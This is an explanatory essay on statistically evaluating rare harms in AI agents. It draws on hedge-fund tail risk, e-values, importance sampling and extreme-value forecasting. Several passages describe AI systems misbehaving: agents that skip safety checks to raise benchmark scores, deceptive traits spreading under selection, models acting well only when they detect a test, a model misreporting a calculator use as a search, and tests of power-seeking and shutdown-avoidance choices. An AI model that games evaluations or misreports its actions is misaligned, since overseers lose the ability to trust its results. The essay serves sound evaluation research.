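Θ = ln(average of *g*^(1 − ρ)) / ((1 − ρ) × Δ),

where Δ is the length of a period in years and ρ sets how heavily losses count. Researchers usually choose a ρ between 2 and 4. The result is the extra annual return, above the risk-free rate, that would be as good as the fund's record if it came with no risk.

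Suppose a strategy gains 6 percent a year above the risk-free rate but has a 10 percent chance each year of losing 30 percent instead. The table compares two possible ten-year records, with ρ = 3.

| Record | Sharpe ratio | Manipulation-proof score |
|---|---|---|
| Nine gains and one loss | 0.2 | −0.3% |
| Ten gains | Infinite | 5.8% |

The score handles the first record better than the Sharpe ratio does. It is slightly negative, meaning an investor with this attitude to risk would have done better with the risk-free asset. But the score can't include a loss that hasn't happened. The strategy has a 35 percent chance of producing the second record, which has no loss, and the score then treats the 6 percent as free of risk.

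The measure is manipulation-proof only when averaged over all possible outcomes. A fund that loses everything scores minus infinity, so the average score for the manager who sells 110 bets a year is also minus infinity. But that manager has a 62 percent chance of finishing year five with a score of 9.5 percent.

Investors can also look for records that are too smooth. Rácz describes the *doubt ratio*, roughly 2 × (average excess return)/(variance) + 1, which becomes very large when returns hardly vary. In a study of 1,710 hedge funds, 34 had doubt ratios above 150, which is suspiciously high, and other statistical tests also flagged 27 of them. But a manager can keep the ratio low by adding ordinary market risk. A fund that fakes 10 percent a year with a standard deviation of 10 percent would have a doubt ratio of only 21.

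### How a search selects for rare harm

A manager designs, or at least runs, each of the schemes above. A search can select the same kind of candidate even if nobody wants it to, because it keeps whatever scores best.

In the earlier example, 150 agents each run on 400 scenarios, with a pass rate of 90 percent and a standard error of 1.5 points. Suppose the evaluation checks whether an agent completes office tasks within a time limit and without breaking its instructions. Eight of the agents have learned to skip a slow check before they change files, which raises their pass rate by 3 points, or two standard errors. But once in 100,000 tasks, skipping the check permanently destroys data.

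If skipping the check gave no advantage, one of these eight agents would win about 5 percent of the time. With the extra 3 points, one of them wins about 86 percent of the time. Such a winner has only a 0.4 percent chance of destroying any data during its 400 scenarios. If it handles a million tasks a day after release, it will destroy data about ten times a day.

Corrections for multiple testing don't solve this problem, because the 3-point difference isn't due to luck. The eight agents would complete more tasks on 400 new scenarios too. Even a perfect correction would show only that the winner's true pass rate is 93 percent, and the pass rate doesn't measure the lost data.

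In an extreme example from finance, Foster and colleagues built a fund that gains an extra 2 percent every six months at the risk of losing everything. Its record had a t-statistic of 17 on the standard test. That result would pass Bonferroni's rule after any realistic search, but a test they designed to account for hidden risks gave a p-value of 0.14.

Several changes that usually improve a search make this problem worse:

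| Search | Chance that a risky agent wins |
|---|---|
| 150 agents, 8 of them risky, 400 scenarios each | 86% |
| The same agents, with 1,600 scenarios each | More than 99.9% |
| 1,500 agents, 80 of them risky, 400 scenarios each | 98% |

With 1,600 scenarios, the standard error falls by half, and the advantage becomes four standard errors instead of two. A safe agent then has almost no chance of winning by luck. The winner's chance of showing the harm during the test rises, but only to 1.6 percent. Testing all the agents on the same scenarios has a similar effect, because a correlation of 0.75 between their errors also halves the random differences between their scores.

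This assumes that accepting the rare harm raises the score. If careless agents also make more ordinary mistakes, they will score worse, and the search will tend to remove them. Whether carelessness raises or lowers the score probably depends on the evaluation. One that rewards speed or the number of completed tasks gives agents a reason to skip precautions. The developer in the example could avoid the problem by failing any agent that changes a file without checking first, but only after realising that the check matters.

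### A simulation of repeated selection

Developers also build new models from earlier ones that did well, so one round of selection can affect the next. *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) studies this with a computer simulation that contains no real AI models. Each simulated model is a collection of "beliefs", and each belief has one number for its effect on the model's alignment score and another for its true value to the world. A belief is deceptive if it raises the score but has a negative true value. Models with higher scores are more likely to produce copies in the next generation.

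The result depends mostly on the correlation ρ between the two numbers. Before any selection, the expected share of deceptive beliefs is

1/4 − arcsin(ρ)/(2π),

which is 25 percent when the test is unrelated to true value and about 10 percent when the correlation is 0.8. With no correlation, selection raised the average share to 35 percent. With a perfect correlation, there were no deceptive beliefs. Yet the final alignment scores were nearly the same at every correlation, between 0.39 and 0.43, while the average true value ranged from −0.03 to 0.40. A developer who watched only the scores could not have distinguished a useless test from a perfect one.

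Eicher then drew beliefs from three groups (benign, neutral and deceptive) and let new ones enter at random in each generation. With strong selection, the average score rose from 0.70 to 0.96. But as selection got stronger, the average true value fell slightly, from −0.058 to −0.083.

Eicher also reports that when the deceptive group supplied 10 percent of the beliefs at the start, the final share of deceptive beliefs was 32 percent. The final figure includes any belief that raises the score and has negative value, and some of those come from the benign and neutral groups, so the two percentages are not directly comparable.

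Updating the test to target common deceptive beliefs did not help by itself, and true value fell. Making the test a better guide to true value reduced deception but also lowered scores. Making both changes and letting new beliefs enter worked best. Deceptive beliefs fell by 8.7 percentage points compared with the baseline, true value rose, and scores stayed about the same. Eicher did not test the three changes in pairs, so it isn't clear whether all three are necessary.

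The simulation supports the idea that selecting on an imperfect test can favour harmful traits. It is weaker evidence about rare harms, because a deceptive belief in the simulation lowers a model's value by a fixed amount, while a hidden tail risk usually does nothing and occasionally causes a disaster. Eicher lists catastrophic beliefs as future work. The size of the effect also depends on the assumed distribution of beliefs, which nobody has measured in real models.

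### How far the comparison with funds holds

The comparison holds even if an agent doesn't intend to deceive. Foster and Young point out that managers who wrongly believe in their own skill can harm investors just as con artists do. They also cite a study by Vikas Agarwal and Narayan Naik, who found that many stock-focused hedge funds have returns like those from selling puts. Some of those funds' managers may have kept using strategies because they seemed to work. An agent that skips a check because training rewarded faster work is in a similar position.

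A bigger difference is that markets put a price on tail risk. In Foster and Young's scheme, an extra 10 percent a year comes with a 1-in-11 chance of ruin, because nobody will pay $10 million for bets that are worth less. Real prices are not exactly fair, and *Tail risk and hedge fund returns* (2012) notes that funds selling crash insurance can earn an attractive premium, so some of their profit is compensation for bearing the risk. Still, investors can use the price to estimate roughly how much tail risk could be behind a given profit.

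Evaluations have no such price, so a developer can't infer from the size of a gain how rare the harm is. The eight agents gained 3 points by taking a shortcut that causes harm once in 100,000 tasks, but they could have gained the same 3 points if it caused harm once in 1,000 tasks or once in a billion. The harm may also fall on people who never agreed to the risk, and unlike an investor's loss, it isn't limited to the amount invested.

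The problem is also less certain to arise with agents, because they have no equivalent of the options market. Any fund manager can sell a put, so Foster and Young can prove that an imitator exists for every skilled manager. An agent can gain from a rare harm only if the tasks contain a shortcut that raises its score and in rare cases causes harm, and training finds that shortcut. Foster and Young's theorem therefore doesn't show that a search over agents must contain a dangerous agent with an excellent score. There seems to be no published estimate of how often real searches do.

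Developers also have an advantage over most hedge-fund investors because they can examine the candidate. They have the model's weights, its instructions and a transcript of everything it did in the test. In the example, the winner lost no data in its 400 scenarios, but the transcripts would show it changing files without checking them, perhaps hundreds of times. A reviewer who looked for missing precautions could find the risk before it caused any harm, much as an investor who saw the fund's positions could find the 110 bets.

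Investors in Lo's second fund could see every trade and still miss the danger, which lay in how the fund would trade if the price fell. An agent's risk may likewise lie in how it would respond to a situation missing from the scenarios, such as the failure of a backup system. Its transcripts would then show nothing unusual, and developers cannot yet reliably predict its response from its weights. Reviewing transcripts should therefore work best for finding risky habits that appear in ordinary tasks, but this conclusion also rests on the comparison with funds and needs testing on real agents.

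## What a clean record can prove

When reviewers can't find a hidden risk in a fund's positions or an agent's transcripts, they can still examine its record. A long run without a disaster is some evidence that disasters are rare. Foster and colleagues designed a test that measures how strong this evidence is. Their test produced the p-value of 0.14 for the fund with a t-statistic of 17.

### The Markov test

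Suppose an investor starts with $1 and compounds a fund's return each period, after subtracting the risk-free rate and the part that came from moving with the market. The final value is *C*. If the manager has no skill, *C* averages at most $1 across all possible outcomes, including crashes that didn't happen. *C* also can't fall below zero, so the chance that it reaches a value *v* is at most 1/*v*, a result known as *Markov's inequality*. A higher chance would push the average above $1. An investor who requires a p-value of 0.05 must therefore see $1 grow to $20.

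A t-test estimates risk from the variation in the recorded returns, so a loss that hasn't happened adds nothing to the estimate. The Markov test relies on the average over all possible outcomes, which a manager can't raise by hiding a loss. Foster and colleagues describe a fund that gains about 0.33 percent a month, with some random variation to make it look natural, and has a 0.33 percent chance each month of losing everything, so it lasts about 25 years on average. If the fund survives 25 years, a t-test would show a highly significant extra return of about 4 percent a year. But $1 would have grown only to about $2.69, so the Markov test gives a p-value of 0.37, which is also the chance that this worthless fund survives that long.

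The drawback is low power. A manager who beats the market by 4 percent every year, with no risk, needs 76 years to turn $1 into $20.

Foster and colleagues recover much of the power by imagining that the investor borrowed money to hold more of the fund. They calculate the final value for several amounts of borrowing, subtract the cost of options that keep the value from falling below zero, and average the results. Without skill, this average still has an expected value of at most $1, so the test remains valid. If the logarithms of the returns follow a normal curve and the analyst knows the best amount to borrow, the test requires a result of √(2 ln(1/*p*)) standard errors. For *p* = 0.05 that is 2.45, compared with 1.64 for a t-test, and the chance of missing skill that the t-test would detect is at most 31 percent. The bound falls to 21 percent for *p* = 0.00001, so the loss is smaller at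 the strict thresholds that a large search requires.

Between November 1976 and December 2010, $1 in Berkshire Hathaway stock grew to $79 after the market adjustment, for a p-value of 0.013. With borrowing allowed, and averaged over five levels of investment from one to five times the original stake, it grew to $1,057, and the p-value fell to 0.00095. Correcting for selection from 500 stocks raises that p-value to 0.475. To pass at the 5 percent level after that correction, $1 would have had to grow to $10,000.

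*A Martingale Test for Alpha* (Foster, Stine and Young, 2008) used an inequality that limits the highest value a fund ever reaches. *A Strategy-Proof Test of Portfolio Returns* (Foster and Young, 2012) requires only that an unskilled manager's returns form a *martingale difference*, meaning that each return averages zero given everything that came before. The market adjustment can break this condition. Suppose a manager doubled the market's returns from 1926 to mid-1968 and then bet against the market just as heavily until 2010. The overall correlation with the market would be about zero, so the adjustment would remove nothing. By mid-1968 the fund would have grown 226-fold with no skill, and a test based on its peak would give a p-value of 0.0044. The Markov test therefore uses only the final value.

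### E-values

*C* is an example of an *e-value*, a non-negative statistic whose expected value is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. *Hypothesis Testing with E-values* (Ramdas and Wang, 2024) explains that an evaluator can reject the null hypothesis at level α when the e-value reaches 1/α, and can use 1 divided by the e-value as a p-value. E-values from successive experiments can be multiplied, even if someone decided to run the second experiment only after seeing the first. *E-values* (2019) shows that e-values for the same hypothesis can also be averaged.

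For an agent, the null hypothesis might be that it fails in at least a fraction *p* of episodes. Imagine a gambler who starts with $1 and bets everything, before each episode, that the agent won't fail. The odds would be fair if the failure rate were exactly *p*, so a clean episode multiplies the money by 1/(1 − *p*) and a failure wipes it out. If the true failure rate is *p* or higher, the gambler has on average no more than $1 at any time. The gambler's money is therefore an e-value. After *n* clean episodes it is 1/(1 − *p*)ⁿ, and the evaluator can rule out a failure rate of *p* when

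(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ α.

The left side is the chance that an agent with failure rate *p* gets through *n* independent episodes without failing, so the e-value test is the same as the ordinary test for zero failures. Solving for *n* gives about ln(1/α)/*p* episodes. With α = 0.05, ln(1/α) is very close to 3, so *n* clean episodes rule out failure rates above about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the *rule of three*.

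Kaur (2026) calculates in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 takes 29,956 clean episodes. This is a modest guarantee for a widely used agent, because a failure rate just below 1 in 10,000 would still mean almost 100 failures a day at a million tasks a day.

This calculation leaves some uncertainty even when all the results are identical, whereas a t-test leaves none. *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (2026), a paper on agents that must learn within safety limits, proves that any valid safety test must also leave some uncertainty, because a process with rare, large harms can produce the same record.

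### If the agent fails once

The gambler who bets everything loses all the money at the first failure and cannot win it back. An evaluator can instead bet about half the money each time. Ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 then takes about 60,000 clean episodes, or 74,000 episodes if one of them is a failure. The evaluator can check the total after every episode and stop as soon as it reaches 1/α, because if the null hypothesis is true, the chance that it ever reaches 1/α is at most α. *CELEUS* (2026) uses this property to stop evaluating a language model once the estimate is precise enough, and *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) applies e-values to the search for failure modes.

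An agent that meets the standard may still fail the strict test. If its true failure rate is 1 in 20,000, half the limit, it has only a 22 percent chance of getting through 30,000 episodes without a failure. At 1 in 100,000, the chance is 74 percent.

Developers usually fix the failures they find, and then want to know how likely a new kind of failure is. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, adapt the betting method to this question. This probability can only fall as testing reveals more kinds of failure, so they can use earlier episodes to put an upper bound on it. They tested the method by drawing repeatedly from about 5,000 real coding sessions, whose failures they had grouped into 538 kinds. It took 3,045 sessions on average to show that the chance of a new kind of failure in the next session was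 below 10 percent. The ordinary test would have required only 29 sessions if none had contained a failure. The method also counts every kind of failure equally, whether it is trivial or destroys a database.

### Episodes matter more than candidates

In the earlier example, the developer tested each of 150 agents on 400 scenarios. The table shows how often agents with different failure rates would have a clean record on tests of various sizes. The middle column is for a test the size of the largest of eight public test suites that Kaur reviewed.

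| True failure rate | 400 episodes | 2,100 episodes | 30,000 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1.8% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 67% | 12% | Under 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 96% | 81% | 5% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.6% | 98% | 74% |

These chances are the same for an agent that is the only candidate, so the main problem is the size of the test. A larger search makes that problem worse.

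Kaur argues that small tests are still useful for common harms. Ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 100 takes 299 clean prompts, and seven of the eight suites have at least that many. A clean result on the 520 prompts of AdvBench, a widely used suite, rules out rates above 1 in 174. But it is very weak evidence for a failure rate of 1 in 2,000 over one of 1 in 1,000, because it lowers the odds of the higher rate by only 23 percent.

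A developer who uses the same episodes to choose among *N* candidates needs more clean episodes. An agent with a failure rate of *p* or more has at most a (1 − *p*)ⁿ chance of a clean record over *n* episodes. By Bonferroni's reasoning, the chance that at least one such agent has a clean record is at most *N* times that. Keeping this chance below α takes about ln(*N*/α)/*p* clean episodes for each candidate.

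| Failure rate to rule out | One agent | Chosen from 150 | Chosen from 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 8,000 | 17,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 80,000 | 168,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 800,000 | 1.7 million |

Increasing the search from 150 candidates to a million roughly doubles the number of episodes each agent needs. Ruling out a harm that is ten times rarer takes ten times as many episodes. If the candidates tend to fail on the same episodes, each of the 150 agents needs between 30,000 and 80,000 episodes.

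Averaging e-values across agents can reduce the number of clean episodes required, but the result doesn't apply to any particular agent. If all 150 agents had clean records on 30,000 episodes, their average e-value would be 20. This would show that at least one of them fails less than once in 10,000 episodes, but not that the agent the developer wants to release is one of those that do.

Running all 150 agents on 80,000 episodes each takes 12 million runs. The developer could instead choose a winner using the original 400 scenarios per agent, then test only that agent on 30,000 new episodes, for a total of 90,000 runs. The selection doesn't affect the second test, so the requirement for one agent applies. That requirement rises if the developer plans to try the runner-up when the winner fails. Allowing for five attempts, each on new episodes, takes about 46,000 episodes per attempt.

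The evaluator can also look for tests that provoke failures more often. Kaur gives a hypothetical campaign by human attackers that would succeed against 90 percent of unsafe models and 10 percent of acceptable ones. If the campaign fails, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. If it would instead succeed against 85 percent of acceptable models, a failed campaign lowers the odds by only a third. To learn these rates, the evaluator has to run the campaign on other models known to be unsafe or acceptable. A hundred attempts within one campaign still count as one trial, because the attackers adapt each attempt to the ones before.

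### Episodes that share a cause

The figure of 30,000 assumes that episodes are independent, but those written from a shared template are not. A standard approximation divides the number of episodes by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number from each template and ρ is the correlation between their outcomes. With 25 per template and a correlation of 0.1, 30,000 episodes count as only about 8,800 independent ones. A clean record would then rule out only failure rates above about 1 in 2,900.

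Developers don't always report enough to make this adjustment. Kaur cites Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reported harmful responses to four of 328 prompts. Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt but didn't report how many of the 1,640 were harmful, so readers can't calculate the rate per response.

A shared cause can also make a sequence of actions much more dangerous than tests of each step suggest. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a hidden condition holds in 1 percent of cases, and an agent can complete either step of a dangerous two-step task only when it holds. Tested separately, each step succeeds 1 percent of the time. An evaluator who treats the steps as independent would estimate the chance of completing both at 1 in 10,000, but the true chance is 1 in 100.

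How much a clean record proves depends on whether the agent would keep its progress after a failed attempt. Suppose evaluators divide a dangerous task into four steps and run an agent ten times on each, and it never succeeds. If any failure in deployment would send the agent back to the first step, the evaluators can conclude with 97.5 percent confidence that it has at most a 1 percent chance of completing the task within 169 attempts at individual steps. If the agent would keep its progress, they can conclude this for only ten attempts. Both figures assume that no step is easier in deployment than in the test, whatever the agent has done before.

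### Tests that differ from deployment

A clean record on one kind of task puts no upper bound on an agent's failure rate on another. The agent might fail only on tasks that are nearly absent from the test but make up most of its real work. Kaur compared two popular safety benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts were over three times as similar to one another as to the queries. The benchmark prompts may still resemble real attacks, which the comparison didn't cover.

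If the developer knows how the test tasks differ from those in deployment, running more episodes can make up for the difference. Suppose no kind of task is more than five times as common in deployment as in the test. The failure rate in deployment is then at most five times the rate in the test, so ruling out a deployment failure rate above 1 in 10,000 takes 150,000 clean episodes instead of 30,000. Li and colleagues include a version of this correction in their method.

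Developers can also make the test more like deployment. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took real ChatGPT conversations, removed the last reply and had a new model write another. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations across several releases. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the predicted rates of bad behaviour were typically wrong by a factor of 1.5, and the method can't measure behaviour rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1 percent of the simulated conversations as tests, about the same as for real conversations, and almost 100 percent of traditional evaluations. An agent that behaves well only when it recognises a test would therefore find it harder to hide its bad behaviour.

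In their largest error, Williams and colleagues predicted that GPT-5.4 would use a browser tool as a calculator but present this as a search in 1.7 cases per 100,000. The actual rate was 35.2, or 21 times as high, mainly because the simulation didn't reproduce the real software environment closely enough. With an error that large, a record that rules out rates above 1 in 10,000 in simulation would rule out only rates above about 1 in 480 in deployment.

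### Harms that the grader misses

An episode counts as clean when nobody notices a harm in it, even if one occurred. If the grader detects half of all harms at random, ruling out a harm rate of 1 in 10,000 takes 60,000 apparently clean episodes. If the grader never detects a particular kind of harm, such as a confidently evasive answer, no number of clean episodes can rule that harm out.

Human reviewers can check a random sample of the grader's decisions. In the coding experiment, Li and colleagues compared checking every session carefully with using a cheap automated grader and correcting for its errors. The second method reduced the average number of carefully checked sessions from 3,045 to 896, but raised the total number of sessions to 8,943. Human review works only if the reviewers can recognise the harm and the harm happens before the episode ends. Finding later harms requires monitoring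 after release.

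## Estimating the probability of harms too rare to sample

Ruling out a harm that occurs once in ten million episodes takes about 30 million episodes without the harm, more than most developers can run and grade. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, use the term *low-probability estimation* for finding the chance that a model produces a certain kind of output when that chance is too small to measure by random sampling. An evaluator can make the harm more common in the sample and correct the estimate accordingly, extrapolate from the queries that come closest to causing the harm, or search for the conditions that trigger it.

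### Importance sampling

Let *p*(*x*) be the probability that a model gives the answer *x* to some query, and let *h*(*x*) be 1 if that answer is harmful and 0 if it isn't. The chance of a harmful answer is the sum over all possible answers,

*P* = Σ *p*(*x*) *h*(*x*).

Plain sampling draws answers from the model and counts the harmful ones. Suppose the evaluator instead draws from a second model, which gives each answer with probability *q*(*x*). Multiplying and dividing each term by *q*(*x*) leaves the sum unchanged:

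*P* = Σ *q*(*x*) × [*p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*)] × *h*(*x*).

This is the average of the last two factors over answers from the second model. With *k* such answers, the estimate is therefore

*P̂* = (1/*k*) Σ [*p*(*xᵢ*)/*q*(*xᵢ*)] *h*(*xᵢ*).

The ratio *p*/*q* is called the *weight*. A harmful answer that is 1,000 times as likely in the second model as in the original counts as a thousandth of an answer. The estimate is correct on average for any second model that can produce every harmful answer the original can. Language models assign a probability to each word or part of a word they write, so an evaluator with access to those probabilities can calculate the weights.

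Suppose a model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 times and a less safe version does so once in ten, and that each harmful answer is 1,000 times as likely to come from the less safe version. About 50 of 500 answers from that version will be harmful. Dividing the harmful fraction by 1,000 gives an estimate of the original model's rate, with a standard error of about 13 percent of its value. Sampling the original model directly would take more than 550,000 answers to be as precise.

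The saving is smaller in practice because the weights vary from answer to answer. The ideal second model would give only harmful answers, in the same proportions as the original model. Every weight would then equal *P*, so a single answer would be enough to determine *P*. Nobody can build that model without already knowing *P*, but evaluators can try to approximate it.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, did this for five open models and 313 harmful requests, none of which used tricks to get around the models' refusals. For each model they made a family of less safe versions, some of them blended with the original, and used a tenth of the requests to pick the one closest to the ideal. The estimates matched those from 10,000 plain samples per request, with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. About 500 samples were enough to estimate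 probabilities near 1 in 10,000. The method also worked for estimating how often two of the models were sycophantic or made up facts, and it helped most where the behaviour was rarest.

The plain samples were revealing too. The table shows the share of requests that got at least one harmful answer.

| Model | One answer | 10,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
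| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The model produced the single answer by always picking the likeliest next word, and the 10,000 answers by random sampling. A request counted toward the 74 percent if even one of its 10,000 answers was harmful, so the figure doesn't mean that most of Llama's answers were harmful. But Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B would have looked equally safe in a test with one answer per request, despite the 10-point gap between them.

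Another language model classified the answers as harmful or safe, and with this many samples, its mistakes matter a lot. If it had wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000, those mistakes alone would have flagged 63 percent of the requests. It flagged only 17.9 percent of requests for Olmo, so its false-alarm rate on Olmo's answers was probably no more than about 1 in 50,000. Unless it made far more mistakes on Llama's answers, false alarms can't explain most of the 74 percent.

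### How importance sampling can miss a harm

Being correct on average is a weak guarantee for an estimate. Suppose a model gives openly harmful answers once in 100,000 times and answers that look like refusals but contain harmful help nine times in 100,000, for a total of 1 in 10,000. A less safe version of the model gives openly harmful answers 10 percent of the time but disguised ones no more often than the original.

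An evaluator who draws 500 answers from it has a 96 percent chance of seeing no disguised ones. The estimate will then be about 1 in 100,000, which is ten times too low, yet its calculated standard error will be only about 13 percent. In the other 4 percent of cases, a disguised answer appears with a weight of 1 and raises the estimate to about 1 in 500, which is 20 times too high. The estimates average to the right value over many repetitions, but an evaluator usually runs the test only once and will probably get a number that is much too low.

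Angell and colleagues could not check for this error in the rarest cases, because their comparison left out requests for which 10,000 plain samples had produced no harmful answer. Some of their estimates are well below the range they could check, including one of about 1 in 200 billion for Phi-4, and there is little reason to trust the exact values of these estimates.

### Estimating without finding an example

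Importance sampling still has to produce the harm at least once, and sometimes that is impossible. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input. Nobody knows a practical way to find an input that produces a particular hash, but the probability of that hash is easy to estimate because hashes behave like random numbers. A model that misbehaves only when it sees a cue nobody can guess might pose a similar problem.

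They therefore tried to estimate probabilities from a model's *activations*, the numbers it calculates internally to produce an answer. One of their methods splits each activation into two uncorrelated parts and treats the parts as independent. It can then combine every first part with every second part, so 65,536 real runs give about 4.3 billion artificial ones.

Wu and Hilton tested ways to estimate such small probabilities on language models with one, two and four layers. Each method had to estimate the probability that a model would choose a particular next word, where the true value was between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. They measured the true probabilities with 4.3 billion runs for each kind of input, but allowed each method only 65,536 runs. Importance sampling did best, followed by the activation method, and both beat plain sampling.

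That ranking depended partly on the scoring. The scoring rule could not handle estimates of zero, and many were zero, so Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's estimates using the true probabilities, which an evaluator of a real model doesn't know. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, scored the methods without the adjustment and found that importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest words.

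They also proposed a method based on *multilevel splitting*, which replaces one rare event with a chain of common ones:

1. Start with a large group of activations typical of the model's normal inputs.
2. Measure how close each one comes to producing the target word, and discard those below some level.
3. Copy the survivors and vary the copies at random, keeping them above that level.
4. Raise the level and repeat until the remaining activations produce the word. Multiply together the share that survived each round.

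If half the samples survive each round, 30 rounds reach a probability of about 1 in a billion. This method had the least bias. When overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally, it did best on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with Wu and Hilton's older activation method on the two-layer one. When underestimates were penalized much more, Wu and Hilton's method did best because its estimates tend to be too high. A developer deciding whether to release a model may reasonably prefer that bias. Both methods can count activations that no real text would produce, and nobody has shown that either works on a large model.

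Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, studied whole passages instead of single words. Their procedure cuts a passage at a random point and has the model write a new ending. It accepts or rejects the new version by a rule that favours extreme passages, then weights the results to correct for this. They used it to estimate how often a small model trained on children's stories writes text that a standard formula rates as very hard to read. With roughly 400 million generated tokens for each method, the procedure measured probabilities orders of magnitude smaller than plain sampling did.

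The procedure needs only the model's output, so outsiders could use it on a model whose weights are secret. But it also needs a score that rises gradually as a passage gets closer to the target. Harm is often all or nothing, so the evaluator must often find a graded substitute, which can be misleading. Here, some of the passages rated hardest to read were one syllable repeated dozens of times. The estimates for the rarest events were also rough, and doubling the length of the runs changed some of them by nearly 100%.

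Some of these problems may eventually be solvable without sampling. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) presents a method that avoids sampling for simple networks with random weights, which are much easier to analyse than a trained language model.

### Forecasting the worst query

These estimates are more useful if a developer can extend them to untested queries. A model that is safe on 1,000 test queries may receive billions after release, and much of the risk can come from the few worst ones. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses the worst queries in a small test to forecast how bad the worst query will be after release. The method starts from each query's *elicitation probability*, the chance that the model shows the harmful behaviour in response to it. Two queries may both get safe answers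 in a single try, even if one would cause harm once in 100,000 tries and the other once in 10 billion.

The forecast takes four steps:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability *p* of each test query.
2. Convert it to a score, *ψ* = −ln(−ln *p*), which rises as *p* rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores, and for each find the share *S* of test queries that score at least as high. Fit the straight line ln *S* = *aψ* + *b*.
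4. For *n* queries, set *S* = 1/*n*, which gives *ψ* = −(ln *n* + *b*)/*a*. Convert this back to a probability with *p* = exp(−*e*^(−*ψ*)).

The straight line comes from *extreme value theory*, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest of many random values. Under fairly general conditions, the largest value follows one of three kinds of distribution. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel distribution, which also describes the best score in a search. Under that assumption, ln *S* falls along a straight line at high scores.

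In practice, each tenfold increase in the number of queries shrinks the logarithm of the worst probability by the same factor. Suppose the worst of 100 queries typically causes harm once in 10^6 tries, and the worst of 1,000 once in 10^5. The exponent has shrunk by a factor of 5/6, so for the worst of 10,000 queries it would be 5 × 5/6, or about 4.17, which means harm about once in 15,000 tries.

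| Number of queries | Elicitation probability of the worst | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | Measured |
| 10,000 | 1 in 15,000 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 3,000 | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 780 | Forecast |

Jones and colleagues tested the method on several Claude models with machine-written queries about 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fits a normal curve to all the scores, was off by 2.4 orders of magnitude.

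The method's forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72 percent of the time. If that figure covers the same forecasts as the average error, the other 28 percent missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Its forecasts were too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for the simpler method. Increasing the number of test queries from 100 to 1,000 cut the average error by about 0.7 orders of magnitude.

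Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which takes little compute but leaves out other ways of giving the same help. In a smaller test that sampled whole answers, the method was right 75 percent of the time about whether the worst query would succeed in more than half of its tries.

In an experiment closer to alignment, Jones and colleagues wrote 100,000 sets of instructions giving a model different jobs and personalities, then asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself. The forecast for the worst instructions missed by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the simpler method. Developers most need a forecast when no instructions in the test have made the bad choice the more likely one. In those cases, the errors were 14 points for the forecast and 18 for the simpler method.

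The forecast assumes that queries in the test and queries after release come from the same source, and that the line stays straight beyond the data. Suppose one query in 50,000 contains a phrase that makes the model misbehave almost every time. A test of 1,000 queries has a 98 percent chance of including none of them, in which case the ten highest scores would not reveal the problem. The published checks extended at most three orders of magnitude beyond the test, but forecasting from 1,000 queries to a billion requires six.

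Angell and colleagues made forecasts without fitting a line. If *F* is the share of test queries with an elicitation probability of at most *t*, the chance that at least one of *n* new queries exceeds *t* is 1 − *F*ⁿ. This worked well when they used 30 percent of 7,725 queries to predict the rest. But the queries were 25 rewordings each of 309 requests, split at random, so nearly every new query reworded a request they had already tested. The method also can't predict an elicitation probability higher than the highest one measured, because *F* is then 1 and the formula gives zero.

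### Searching for failures directly

An evaluator who wants to fix a failure may not care how common it is and can simply look for one. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, an early DeepMind study, searched for failures in agents that drove a simulated car or kept a simulated human body standing. The typical standing agent fell once in 110,000 episodes. An evaluator using random tests would have needed more episodes than the 300,000 the agent trained for to have a 95 percent chance of seeing a fall.

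Uesato and colleagues recorded how earlier, weaker versions of each agent failed during training. They trained a network on these records to predict the chance of failure from the starting conditions, such as the shape of the road. They then drew many starting conditions at random, ran the agent on the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the agent failed.

| Typical number of episodes needed | Car | Standing body |
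|---|---|---|
| To find a failure, random tests | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| To find a failure, directed search | 5 | 33 |
| To estimate the failure rate, random tests | 11,000 | 510,000 |
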